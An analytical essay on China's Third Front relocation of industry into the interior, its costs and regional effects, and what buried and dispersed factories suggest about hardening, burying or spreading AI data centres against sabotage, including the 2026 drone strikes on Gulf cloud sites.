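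The steelworks itself is one of the Third Front plants that still do well, according to Batson (2020) in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*. Others were much less successful. Naughton reports that in 1985, some 20 years after the programme began, the Jiuquan steelworks in the north-west produced 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel. Shuicheng, in Guizhou, produced 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel. Both evidently had working blast furnaces but very little capacity to turn the iron into steel.

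Remoteness alone does not seem to explain such results. Naughton mentions that the Soviet steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, was Moscow's cheapest supplier in the 1950s despite the distance. The steelworks stood in a district that had produced iron for centuries. An inland plant could compete if it had good ore and transport, but planners who prioritized steep valleys had fewer such sites to choose from.

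### Moving factories and people

The state moved nearly 400 enterprises from coastal cities to the mountains, by Meyskens's count. More plants were built new than moved, according to iiab.live's *Third Front (China)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Unlike moving a plant, building a new one did not interrupt production elsewhere, but it still took staff and equipment from working factories.

Provinces carried out smaller moves of their own. Shandong sent 16 machinery factories from its coastal cities to its mountainous interior and six larger ones out of the province. Shanghai moved factories to the hills of southern Anhui or built copies of them there, and these plants employed at least 100,000 people.

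Many workers volunteered. Others received transfer orders, which were hard to refuse because anyone who argued for a different policy risked being denounced as a traitor. Most of the specialists and workers from the cities were young men. At the more remote sites they lived in group tents, slept on thatched mats and went long periods without seeing their families. In *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China*, a review of Meyskens's book, Lüthi (2020) notes that rural labourers often found life on the construction sites better than at home, while people from the cities usually found it worse.

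The hurried choice of sites also caused lasting problems. The Hailin bearing factory stood about 50 miles from the city of Tianshui, on a site whose water turned out to be contaminated. Lorries were still bringing in drinking water in the 1980s.

### The plutonium plant at Fuling

The most extreme use of caves was Project 816, a plant to make plutonium for nuclear weapons inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. Construction began in 1967 and continued until the government cancelled the project in 1984. According to Chinese accounts published since the government declassified the site in 2002, about 60,000 people in total worked on the project, most of them soldiers, and it cost 746 million yuan.

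The workers removed about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock, five times as much as at Arboga. They created about 104,000 square metres (1.1 million square feet) of floor space, nearly as much as the Mittelwerk had. When the project ended, they had finished roughly 85 per cent of the building work and installed 60 per cent of the equipment, and the plant never produced any plutonium.

Secrecy was more successful. In 1988 Naughton knew only that the nuclear ministry had begun a "rear base area" in 1966. He guessed that it might be in western Hunan or south-west Hubei and the government might have abandoned it. But the plant, which is now a tourist attraction, took more than 17 years to build, so it could not have helped in the wars that China feared in the 1960s.

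### How much China invested

The table gives Naughton's figures for the share of national investment that went to the Third Front region and to Sichuan, its largest province.

| | Third Front region: all investment | Sichuan: all investment | Sichuan: industrial investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | – | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| 1966–70 | 52.7% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| 1971–75 | 41.1% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

Sichuan's share nearly doubled in the late 1960s and then fell almost to its old level. This agrees with other evidence that the main effort in the south-west was short. The whole region's share stayed high for longer.

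These figures overstate the extra investment, because the region, which had about 20 per cent of China's population, would have received some money anyway. Batson reports that its provinces received 30 per cent of national investment or less before and after the campaign and about 50 per cent during it. The campaign therefore diverted at least 20 per cent of national investment at its height.

Only part of the money went directly into weapons. At the peak, from 1969 to 1971, arms production took 11 per cent of all state investment. In Sichuan, military industry received 22.8 per cent of industrial investment between 1950 and 1981. Much of the programme's remaining money went into the steel, coal, electricity, machinery and transport that arms factories depend on. In this respect Chinese planners went further than Germany, which had mostly hidden its arms factories and left their suppliers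 exposed.

The copied Wikipedia article puts total spending from 1964 to 1980 at 205 billion yuan, or 39 per cent of national investment. The Australian Consulate-General in Chengdu gives a similar share, nearly 40 per cent. Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion yuan, but the decimal point must be misplaced, since he also writes that the programme cost more than the first five-year plan and the Great Leap Forward combined.

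### What it cost in output

Naughton had to piece together his 1988 article from scattered sources. In 1982, soon after the ban on mentioning the programme ended, he copied every reference to a Third Front plant that he found in a university library in Wuhan onto an index card. He left China with more than a hundred cards. The article combines such references with provincial yearbooks and official chronologies. Where a source gave only the value of a plant's fixed assets, he could estimate the investment using a rule of thumb that one yuan of assets took about 1.5 yuan of investment to create.

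Naughton estimated the industrial loss at 10 to 15 per cent. Economists who later modelled the programme took this to mean that Third Front plants were less productive by that amount. Any such estimate depends on the assumption that the state would have invested the same money elsewhere and earned returns similar to those of ordinary plants, although the Cultural Revolution disrupted those plants too. Naughton's evidence may also lean towards failures, because much of it came from Chinese economists of the early 1980s who were criticising Mao-era policies.

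Even so, later evidence supports Naughton's view that the programme was immensely wasteful. Officials who reviewed the projects in 1984 judged only 48 per cent of them successful. If the other 52 per cent cost as much on average as the successful ones, they cost about 107 billion yuan in total. An economist lamented in one of the articles that Naughton read in 1982 that China had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front. The two figures are close, although the economist's may have been a rough guess. Naughton adds that many plants produced nothing and many others assembled tiny batches practically by hand.

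Meyskens is more favourable to the programme than Naughton, but his estimate of its success rate is almost the same. According to Lüthi, Meyskens thinks about half of the projects were economically viable. The two historians differ mainly in how they value that half. Meyskens counts the railways, power stations and factories that the interior would otherwise have gained later or not at all, whereas Naughton compares them with what the same money could have built elsewhere. Some of the unviable projects were military plants that are now obsolete. These may have done what their planners wanted despite failing as businesses.

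Haste caused much of the waste. Mao kept pressing for earlier deadlines and said he could not sleep peacefully until the work was done. Officials competing for scarce resources promised impossibly fast construction, and some let surveying, design and building go ahead at the same time. Fan and Zou report that many projects ran several times over budget and finished years late. China was at peace with both of the enemies it feared for almost all of this time, but its leaders had convinced themselves that war was close, so they gave up the main advantage of building in peacetime.

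### Why the host regions gained and the country lost

Fan and Zou studied whether the factories had helped the places that received them. This is usually hard to establish because governments tend to put factories where the economy is already promising, but Third Front planners chose steep land near railways. Once Fan and Zou allowed for slope and distance to a railway, a prefecture's earlier population density, urbanisation and industry did not predict how much Third Front industry it received.

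For every extra percentage point of a prefecture's workers who had been in Third Front plants in 1985, private manufacturers employed about 1.6 percentage points more of its workforce in 2004, a quarter of a century after the programme had wound down. The average share was only 2.7 per cent, so this is a large effect. Private firms in these places were also about 10 per cent more productive, and factory wages were about 3 per cent higher.

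Railways alone might have caused this growth, so Fan and Zou compared places that were near a railway in 1962 with places that the network reached only by 1980, when most of the Third Front money had been spent. By 2004 both groups had had railways for decades, but the earlier group had received far more factories. This comparison gave a larger effect, of 2.1 percentage points.

Shiyan and Xiangxi were the final two candidates for the same factory, so comparing them is a simpler test. In 2004 private manufacturers employed 5.6 per cent of workers in Shiyan and 2.0 per cent in Xiangxi. One pair of places proves little, but the gap is consistent with the wider results.

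The gains probably came from people learning a trade, finding suppliers and starting their own firms. The plants did not increase migration from other prefectures, so most of the new factory workers seem to have been local people who left farming.

The country as a whole could lose even when a mountain district gained, because a factory on the coast would have had the same kinds of effects there. Suppose that a factory brings 100 new jobs to its district wherever it is built, but each worker produces a fifth less in the mountains than on the coast. The mountain district is better off than it was without the factory, but the country loses a fifth of what those workers could have produced on the coast.

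Fan and Zou found no sign that factories did much more good in poor districts than in richer ones, a difference that could still have made building inland worthwhile. The effect was practically the same in the more and less urban halves of their sample. Manufacturing was 15 to 30 per cent more efficient outside the Third Front region than inside it, and moving a worker from farming to industry raised output by about a quarter more outside the region. *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou 2021), the article's final version, concludes that the programme reduced regional inequality but probably made the national economy less efficient.

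The local gains are better established than the national loss. Fan and Zou could not measure how the same factories would have performed on the coast, so they inferred it from differences between poorer and richer parts of the interior. Their efficiency gap also dates from the 2000s, after two decades of foreign trade and market reform on the coast, and may have been smaller in 1965.

A rough calculation suggests that China lost less from poor locations than from failed projects. If the programme diverted 20 per cent of national investment to places where it was 15 to 30 per cent less productive, the country lost 3 to 6 per cent of the output that its new investment could have produced. If half of all investment went to the region and about half of the projects there failed, roughly a quarter of national investment produced little. That quarter overstates the loss the programme caused, because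 some of those projects would have failed anywhere, but it would have to be several times too high for poor locations to have been the larger loss.

### Closures and the return to the cities

Relations with the United States improved from 1971, and planners began moving money towards consumer goods. By the late 1970s the state was paying only to finish plants already under construction. The next government, under Deng Xiaoping, had to decide what to do with skilled people and good machines in places where they were hard to use.

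China tried to keep working teams together. Between 1979 and 1982, about 20,000 members of the army's engineering corps moved to Shenzhen, the new export zone beside Hong Kong. In 1985, Chinese newspapers reported that enterprises were leaving "the deep mountains and old forests". The manager of a brick factory in Zhejiang wrote to one of the papers, offering a Third Front plant spare room on his site and a supply of bricks. By 1987, Shanghai and Anhui were converting the plants of their Small Third Front.

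The Second Automobile Works eventually moved to the large city of Wuhan and formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers. Some of the electronics factories in Guizhou opened offices in Shenzhen as soon as the special economic zone there was set up, and many later moved from the mountains to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital. Mergers then brought them into the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, which set up its national headquarters in Shenzhen in 2021. Naughton stresses that the group still makes military electronics. China wanted these factories to keep serving its armed forces and found that they could do so better in cities.

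Something similar had happened after the war with Japan. Heavy industry and other makers of producer goods had grown from less than 10 per cent of Sichuan's industrial output in 1936 to 40 per cent in 1943. When the war ended, most of the workers from elsewhere and many of the factories went back to the coast. Relocating industry for defence can therefore mean paying to move it twice, once when the threat appears and again when it passes.

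The plants that stayed had mixed results. *Afterlives of the Third Front* (Kendall, 2024) describes how critics in the Deng years dismissed the programme as economically outdated, and how local governments have since turned some of its sites into museums, parks and hotels.

### Whether it made China safer

No enemy attacked the Third Front, so nobody can compare bombed and unbombed plants as the US Strategic Bombing Survey did in Germany. The case for the programme is that it was insurance, which is not wasted merely because the attack never came. An attacker in 1964 could have destroyed much of Chinese industry by hitting 14 cities, and a second industrial base would have let the country go on fighting. The Chinese historian Chen Donglin, whom Meyskens cites, argues that war was unlikely but that ignoring the possibility would have meant gambling with the nation's fate.

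The Soviet Union's experience offers some support for this argument. In 1941 about 80 per cent of its military industry was in the west, in the path of the German invasion, and it had to evacuate more than a third of that capacity eastward during 1941 and 1942. Mao wanted to avoid a similar evacuation. Supporters also argue that building the Third Front showed China was determined to fight a long war, which might have discouraged an attack.

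Naughton doubts that the Third Front's small, half-finished machinery plants would have survived a nuclear war or mattered in one, since an attacker would have aimed at China's nuclear forces and large cities. In his view, the plants were purely symbolic in the rivalry with the two superpowers and never brought any concrete military benefit.

The timing also weakens the case. Lüthi points out that by 1965 the United States and China had signalled to each other that they wanted to confine the war to Indochina. The Chengdu–Kunming railway opened just as China's support for North Vietnam was winding down. Many plants took several years to begin production, and some of the most important were still unfinished at the most dangerous moment, in the late summer of 1969, when Chinese leaders believed a Soviet attack was imminent. Lüthi concludes that the programme helped Mao survive politically more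 than it helped China survive.

Concealment weakens the argument that the programme deterred an attack, because a hidden industrial base can discourage an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists. American or Soviet intelligence may well have found the larger sites, which would have helped deterrence but left the plants more exposed to attack. The best evidence of deterrence would be American or Soviet war plans that took China's inland industry into account. Without such evidence, supporters can show only that the programme might have helped deter an attack.

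Lüthi thinks satellites and guided weapons have since made hiding factories in deep valleys less useful, but the Third Front still supports the case for having more than one source of essential goods. China's leaders seem to agree on the second point. In July 2024 the Communist Party resolved to develop a "strategic hinterland" and prepare backup plans for key industries, which some observers call a new Third Front. The South China Morning Post reports that the plan may have a military side but appears mainly intended to protect the economy from foreign technology restrictions and broken supply chains.

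## Putting AI data centres underground: what the record of buried factories shows

In 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM, which would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The argument over it depends partly on whether a state could put its largest AI data centres out of reach. Building the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Later that year, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argued that the data centres holding this hardware are so large, and give off so much heat, that a state could not easily bury them to escape conventional attack. It added that protecting them would take time and effort that the state needed for the race itself.

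Hendrycks and Khoja were answering several critics, including Wildeford and Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wildeford and Delaney accept that current AI development relies on large data centres, but think a sufficiently motivated state might build hardened ones underground, and might conceal them well enough for a project to proceed in relative secrecy. In their view, even a successful attack might not end the project, because the state could rebuild or move its training elsewhere.

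The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that burial would be difficult, and they advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. That advice would be pointless if hardening were impossible. Wildeford and Delaney say only that a state could "potentially" do it. The remaining dispute is over how long burial would take, how much it would cost and what would still be exposed. Neither article gives figures for these, but the records of buried factories from the 1940s and 1950s provide some.

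### Data centres already in rock

Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They have done so mostly for free cooling and security, the two reasons Kušec (2026) gives in *Bunkeri i rudnici postaju digitalne tvrđave* ("Bunkers and mines are becoming digital fortresses").

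The best-known underground data centre is Pionen, a former civil defence shelter under about 30 metres of granite in Stockholm, which the internet company Bahnhof opened in 2008. It is tiny by current standards, with a cooling plant built to remove about 1.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. Lefdal, in a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast, is far larger. When it opened in 2017, it had about 120,000 square metres (1.3 million square feet) of space available, slightly more than the Mittelwerk rocket factory, and its owners planned for at least 200 MW. Cold water from the fjord cools it.

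The Chinese internet company Tencent dug a data centre into a hill in Guizhou, one of the provinces that received Third Front industry. The tunnels cover more than 30,000 square metres, and Tencent planned to install 300,000 servers. If each server drew 400 watts, the full site would need about 120 MW. *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, 2025) describes Intacture, a data centre that builders are fitting into a working mine in Italy, alongside stores of cheese, wine and apples.

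The table compares the three established sites with the largest AI campuses, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch, a research group, measures IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware.

| Site | Setting | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | Former shelter | About 1.5 MW of cooling |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Tunnels in a hill | About 120 MW when full (rough estimate) |
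| Lefdal, Norway | Former mine | At least 200 MW planned |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | Surface | 824 MW in November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Surface | 946 MW in November 2026 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | Surface | 1,037 MW in November 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Surface | 2,263 MW planned for 2028 |

Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Errors of that size would not close the gap between the surface campuses and the underground sites. New Carlisle has about five times the power that Lefdal's owners planned for, and could use more electricity than the city of San Diego does on average.

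### Space

Size is the weaker of Hendrycks and Khoja's two objections. AI chips sit in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws up to about 120 kilowatts (kW), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). At 120 kW each, a data centre with one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power needs about 8,300 racks. The Mittelwerk's 1.2 million square feet would give each rack 144 square feet, about twice the space that Daimler-Benz allowed for each worker at its Goldfisch engine plant.

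Newer racks need even less room for the same power. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack, so about 4,400 racks would use a gigawatt. Nvidia has announced racks of up to 600 kW for 2027, and fewer than 1,700 of those would use a gigawatt. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* attributes this trend to the short reach of copper cables, which carry the fastest links between chips. To make a more powerful machine, engineers therefore have to pack more chips into each rack.

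Actual data centres are much less compact. Epoch AI cites a blueprint showing that one of the eight computing buildings at Abilene covers 484,960 square feet. At that size, all eight would cover about 3.9 million square feet, more than three times the area of the Mittelwerk. They take up only about a tenth of the campus, which also holds the energy and cooling equipment. Developers on cheap Texas land have little reason to save space, so their layout is a poor guide to the minimum area needed. It suggests, though, that a state could fit the computers into a fairly compact underground site but would still need a lot of equipment on the surface.

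Many of the wartime sites would also have been unsuitable because AI racks are so heavy. A single rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The two-ton lift at Porta Westfalica might not have carried one, and the plank floors in some of the Mittelwerk's cross tunnels would hardly have held rows of them. Sites with level access and solid floors, such as Muskö's docks or the Mittelwerk's main tunnels, would have been more useful than deep salt mines.

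### Heat

Heat is a more serious objection. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a gigawatt site must continuously remove about a gigawatt of heat. Warming a kilogram of water by 10 °C takes about 42 kilojoules, so removing a gigawatt (one million kilojoules a second) this way takes about 24,000 kilograms of water, or 24 cubic metres, every second. That is roughly two million cubic metres a day, the flow of a small river.

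No wartime factory had to remove as much heat as a gigawatt data centre would produce. The builders at Porta Westfalica even had to install heaters. American underground military sites of the 1950s gave off between 1.2 and 4.4 MW of heat, and a gigawatt is more than 200 times the highest of those figures. At the 7 watts per square foot that Bradley Peavy calculated in 1959, the cool rock around a site as large as the Mittelwerk would absorb about 8 MW, less than 1 per cent of the total.

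A reservoir inside the hill would not last long either. The one in the American test absorbed 1.8 MW for 117 hours, which is as much heat as a gigawatt site produces in about 13 minutes. To store enough water to absorb a full day's heat, builders would have to dig out about 650,000 cubic metres of rock, more than 40 per cent of what Chinese soldiers and workers removed at the Fuling plutonium plant. A smaller reservoir could still be useful, because 13 minutes should be long enough to save the state of a training run and shut down properly.

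But the flow is manageable if a large body of water is nearby. A round tunnel about four metres across could carry 24 cubic metres a second, with the water moving at two metres a second. Its cross-section would be about a seventh of that of one of the Mittelwerk's main tunnels. The site would need one such tunnel to bring water in and another to take it out. Swedish engineers were digging far larger water tunnels for power stations in the 1950s. The Muskö naval base already uses seawater for cooling, though on a much smaller scale.

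Recent hardware makes the task somewhat easier. NVIDIA cools its Vera Rubin racks with liquid at 45 °C, so the outside water does not have to be very cold. If that water arrived at 15 °C and left at 35 °C, the site would need only 12 cubic metres a second.

A site without a river or coast could evaporate water in cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10 °C, so about 0.4 cubic metres a second would be enough for a gigawatt. But the towers have to stand in the open air. Supermicro's design uses towers of 1 MW each, so a gigawatt would need about a thousand. An attacker could destroy them and leave the buried chips unharmed but unusable. Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, so an attacker could also use the towers to judge what was underneath.

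Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that heat makes burying data centres difficult, but the heat mainly limits where a state can dig. A hill beside a fjord or a large river could house a gigawatt data centre, while most of the mines and quarries that Germany used could not.

### Power

Electricity may be a harder problem than heat, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention it in this argument. The German plants mostly used outside power, which was a weak point at both Goldfisch and the Mittelwerk.

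A gigawatt data centre depends far more on outside power. Epoch usually adds 20 to 40 per cent to IT power for cooling and other losses, which brings the total to between 1.2 and 1.4 gigawatts. The IEA finds that a data centre supplying itself with gas-fired power needs generating capacity 30 to 70 per cent above its demand. On these figures, a self-sufficient site would need a power station of 1.6 to 2.4 gigawatts.

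Part of that margin covers sudden changes in load. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data. A rack's power draw can go from about 30 per cent to 100 per cent and back within milliseconds, according to NVIDIA, and across a whole data hall the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Operators smooth these swings with capacitors and batteries, but these batteries store only enough energy for seconds or minutes.

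Putting the power station underground as well would roughly double the heat that has to leave the hill, because a gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off the other half as heat. The plant would also need air, an exhaust and a pipeline. Emergency diesel generators don't need a pipeline, but they burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. At 1.2 gigawatts, that is about 7 million litres a day, or some 200 road tankers.

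The most promising option is probably to put the data centre in the same mountain as a hydroelectric station. Sweden built many of its power stations in rock, and the water that drives the turbines could also cool the chips. To generate a gigawatt from a drop of 500 metres, a station must pass about 225 cubic metres of water a second, nine times what the cooling needs. The dam would still be exposed to attack, and few countries have suitable sites they are not already using.

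In other respects, a data centre would be easier to run underground than a factory was. It does not need daily deliveries of parts, so a railway collapse like the one that crippled Germany's scattered industry would do it much less harm. It also needs few workers, so a small lift like the one at Tarthun would matter less. Modern builders would still have to keep the air dry, as the Swedes did.

Power cuts would also be less damaging than a direct hit. A developer that regularly saves copies of a model during training would lose the work done since the last copy, plus the time the power was out. To stop the work for long, an attacker would have to keep cutting the supply, as the Allies did with German oil. Burying the chips would therefore protect a state most against a short attack, provided it could repair its power lines quickly.

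### Time and money

The Mittelwerk is a misleading guide to how fast a state could bury its computing, because prisoners fitted it out in tunnels that largely existed already. Sweden's record is more relevant. Saab's plant at Linköping took two years and nine months to build, and the Arboga workshop took almost four years. A site with the Mittelwerk's floor area would be about four times the size of Arboga. At Arboga's daily rate, digging out as much rock as was removed at Fuling would take about nine years. These times are upper limits, because modern machines dig much faster and crews could work from several entrances at once. Using an existing mine would save much of the digging.

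Developers build much faster on the surface. Work on the first gigawatt of a campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began in 2025, with the first 200 MW due online in 2026. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, an underground site planned to match the record when digging began would have about a tenth of the record capacity after the 33 months that Linköping took. Epoch's list of planned sites implies slower growth, with a doubling about every 16 months until 2028, which would leave the site with about a quarter of the record.

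A long dig need not use up the chips' working life, because a state would order them when the halls were nearly ready. Otherwise the delay would matter, since cloud companies commonly write off servers over five or six years and 33 months is about half of that. The state could also refill the halls with new chips several times, given that Saab used its underground workshops for more than half a century.

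The site's design would become outdated faster than the chips would. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. Halls designed for 120 kW racks could open just as 600 kW racks arrived, with pipes and cables in the wrong places. Builders could leave room for larger pipes and cables, but they would have to guess how much, just as Swedish designers had to guess how large future bombs would be.

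Cost is unlikely to stop a determined state from building data centres underground. The first gigawatt of the UAE campus is expected to cost $30 billion, most of it probably for chips and other equipment. If digging and fitting out 1.2 million square feet of rock halls cost $2,000 per square foot, the total would be $2.4 billion, or 8 per cent of the cost of that first gigawatt. American planners in the 1950s put the extra cost of building a precision factory underground at 44 per cent, but the building was probably a much larger share of such a factory's cost.

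Data centres can be protected more cheaply above ground. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* cites an estimate that perimeter walls, protection for servers and similar features add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels and has an interest in making protection sound affordable. These features are also meant for smaller threats than a heavy bomb.

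Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest point is therefore about how long it takes to go underground. A state that moved its existing chips would lose the use of them during the move, as Junkers lost three months of engine production when it moved into the Mittelwerk. Building a new underground site would avoid that loss, but the state's surface data centres would remain exposed until the new site was ready. Digging is most useful to a government that starts years before it expects to be threatened, as Sweden did and Germany did not.

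### What a hit would do

Burying a data centre could be more worthwhile than burying an aircraft factory, because the equipment inside is more fragile. German machine tools often survived a collapsed roof, but electrical gear and test equipment were much easier to ruin. Racks of chips, with their cables, pumps and coolant pipes, are more like the test equipment than the machine tools.

The attacks of March 2026 support this comparison. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks caused structural damage, cut off power and set off fire-suppression systems, and the water did further damage. The Straits Times reported that the company's services in the region were still disrupted in September. The war may explain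 part of that delay, since a company has little reason to install new servers where drones may strike again.

Rock would have kept those drones away from the servers, but the data centres might still have shut down, because disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can also take a large group of computers offline. Brookings warns that building underground and other hardening may not reliably protect against sustained attacks by cheap drones or the loss of outside power. The Allies needed thousands of bombers to disrupt the services that German factories used, but drones that can hit an individual transformer could make this kind of attack much cheaper.

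Even rock gives less protection than it did in 1944. Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant Iran built inside a mountain, is commonly said to lie 80 to 90 metres down, deeper than the Mittelwerk. American bombers attacked it on 22 June 2025 with the heaviest penetrating bombs the United States had. President Trump said the attacks had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The head of the CIA said key sites would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected very significant damage at Fordow because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration, but his inspectors had not been inside to check. These estimates cover more than Fordow and leave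 the state of its halls uncertain. But they show that a deep site can no longer count on the near-immunity the Mittelwerk had, at least against the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

### Plans made in 2026

The war with Iran made governments and companies think about missiles as well as intruders. Few data-centre companies were building underground when the attacks began, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Semafor that protection against missiles had "not been the top priority". Companies had worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and had spent their money on barriers, fences and blast-proof windows.

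By the autumn, firms were offering underground designs. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes a plan for up to 1,000 MW of computing on 30 acres, without grid electricity or municipal water. Thirty acres is about 1.3 million square feet, close to the Mittelwerk's floor area, so the claim about space is plausible. Supplying the power and removing the heat on such a small plot would be much harder. The company hopes to sign its first licensing deals in Virginia in 2027, so it has yet to show that the system works.

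The US military may get much smaller sites. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that Traysar, which has developed a truck-mounted drilling platform, is working with the computing company Armada on AI data centres that crews can bury quickly. Armada specialises in computing close to where the data is used. Such units could run finished models for troops in the field but would be far too small to train the most advanced ones.

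The largest project under review is the UAE's AI campus near Abu Dhabi, planned as 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single 10-square-mile site. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were revising the plan. The government is considering putting parts of the campus and of another large infrastructure project underground, as *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) also reports. G42, the Emirati company leading the campus project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

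Two of Reuters' sources said officials are considering using mountains for the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's. These would probably need far less power than a site for training models. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have both mountains and a coast, so seawater for cooling would be nearby. Cooling all 5 gigawatts with water that warmed by 10 °C would take about 120 cubic metres a second.

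The first gigawatt is expected to stay on its original site, near an air base that hosts American troops. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that they said showed its location. Officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling for the project. They are likely to spread the remaining 4 gigawatts over several sites around the country.

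## Spreading and hiding AI computing: what the record of dispersal shows

The UAE may now spread its AI campus over several sites, but Amazon had already dispersed the data centres that drones hit there in March 2026. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, divides each region into availability zones, which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes as separate data centres that back one another up when a fire or power cut disables one. The UAE region had three zones. The backup worked when drones hit one zone but failed when they hit a second.

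### Amazon's backups in the Gulf

AWS (2026) logged the events publicly. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects hit a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power and its generators. Amazon's main storage service kept working normally because engineers had designed it to survive the total loss of one zone. About 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone lost power while the first was still down. Many requests to store or fetch data then failed, and customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. At almost the same time, a zone in Bahrain lost power after a drone struck nearby.

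Amazon did not name the attacker in its log. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 March that the drones were Iranian. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard later claimed responsibility and gave Amazon's support for the US military as its reason.

Amazon repeatedly lengthened its recovery estimate, from hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months by 30 April. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in the first UAE zone. The whole Bahrain region went offline in April, when a second zone failed, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that all data held only there is gone. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from the database company MongoDB, warned that workloads in Bahrain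 could no longer move to other regions or use backups.

An Oracle data centre in Dubai was damaged about a month after the first strikes, according to Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. These included Amazon's site in Bahrain, which Iran hit again on 21 July. The report dates the first attack on that site to 30 April, but Amazon's log shows damage in Bahrain from 2 March.

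The planners of the V-2 rocket followed much the same rule as Amazon in wanting three sources for each outside component. The rule works well against accidents. If each of three sites has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. But an enemy who can hit one site can usually hit its neighbour, so failures caused by attack are not independent and the calculation does not apply to them.

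Distance helped more than the number of zones did. Most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they had copied out in time. Amazon advised them to move as far as Europe, Asia or the United States. Distance had also protected Focke-Wulf's eastern plants until bombers could reach them.

The best-documented effects of the strikes were on banks and payment platforms, so they are only indirect evidence about AI training. An AI developer could save its most valuable data more easily than a bank could, because a partly trained model is a set of files that can be copied to another continent. To continue training, the developer would also need many chips elsewhere.

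### Splitting a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over hundreds of thousands of steps or more. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate a small change to every parameter and apply it. The simplest way to use several sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and a share of every batch. The sites must then exchange and average their changes before any can begin the next step.

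Suppose a model has one trillion parameters of two bytes each. One exchange is then 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and takes 16 seconds on a link that carries one terabit a second. If the computing in each step takes 5 seconds, the chips are idle about three-quarters of the time.

One remedy is a much faster link. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would join the sites in a ring. The link would carry 6,000 terabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even with a model of 72 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds.

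The run would take at most 5 per cent longer than on a single campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built this network, and the estimate assumes engineers have already solved the problems of coordinating the chips within each site.

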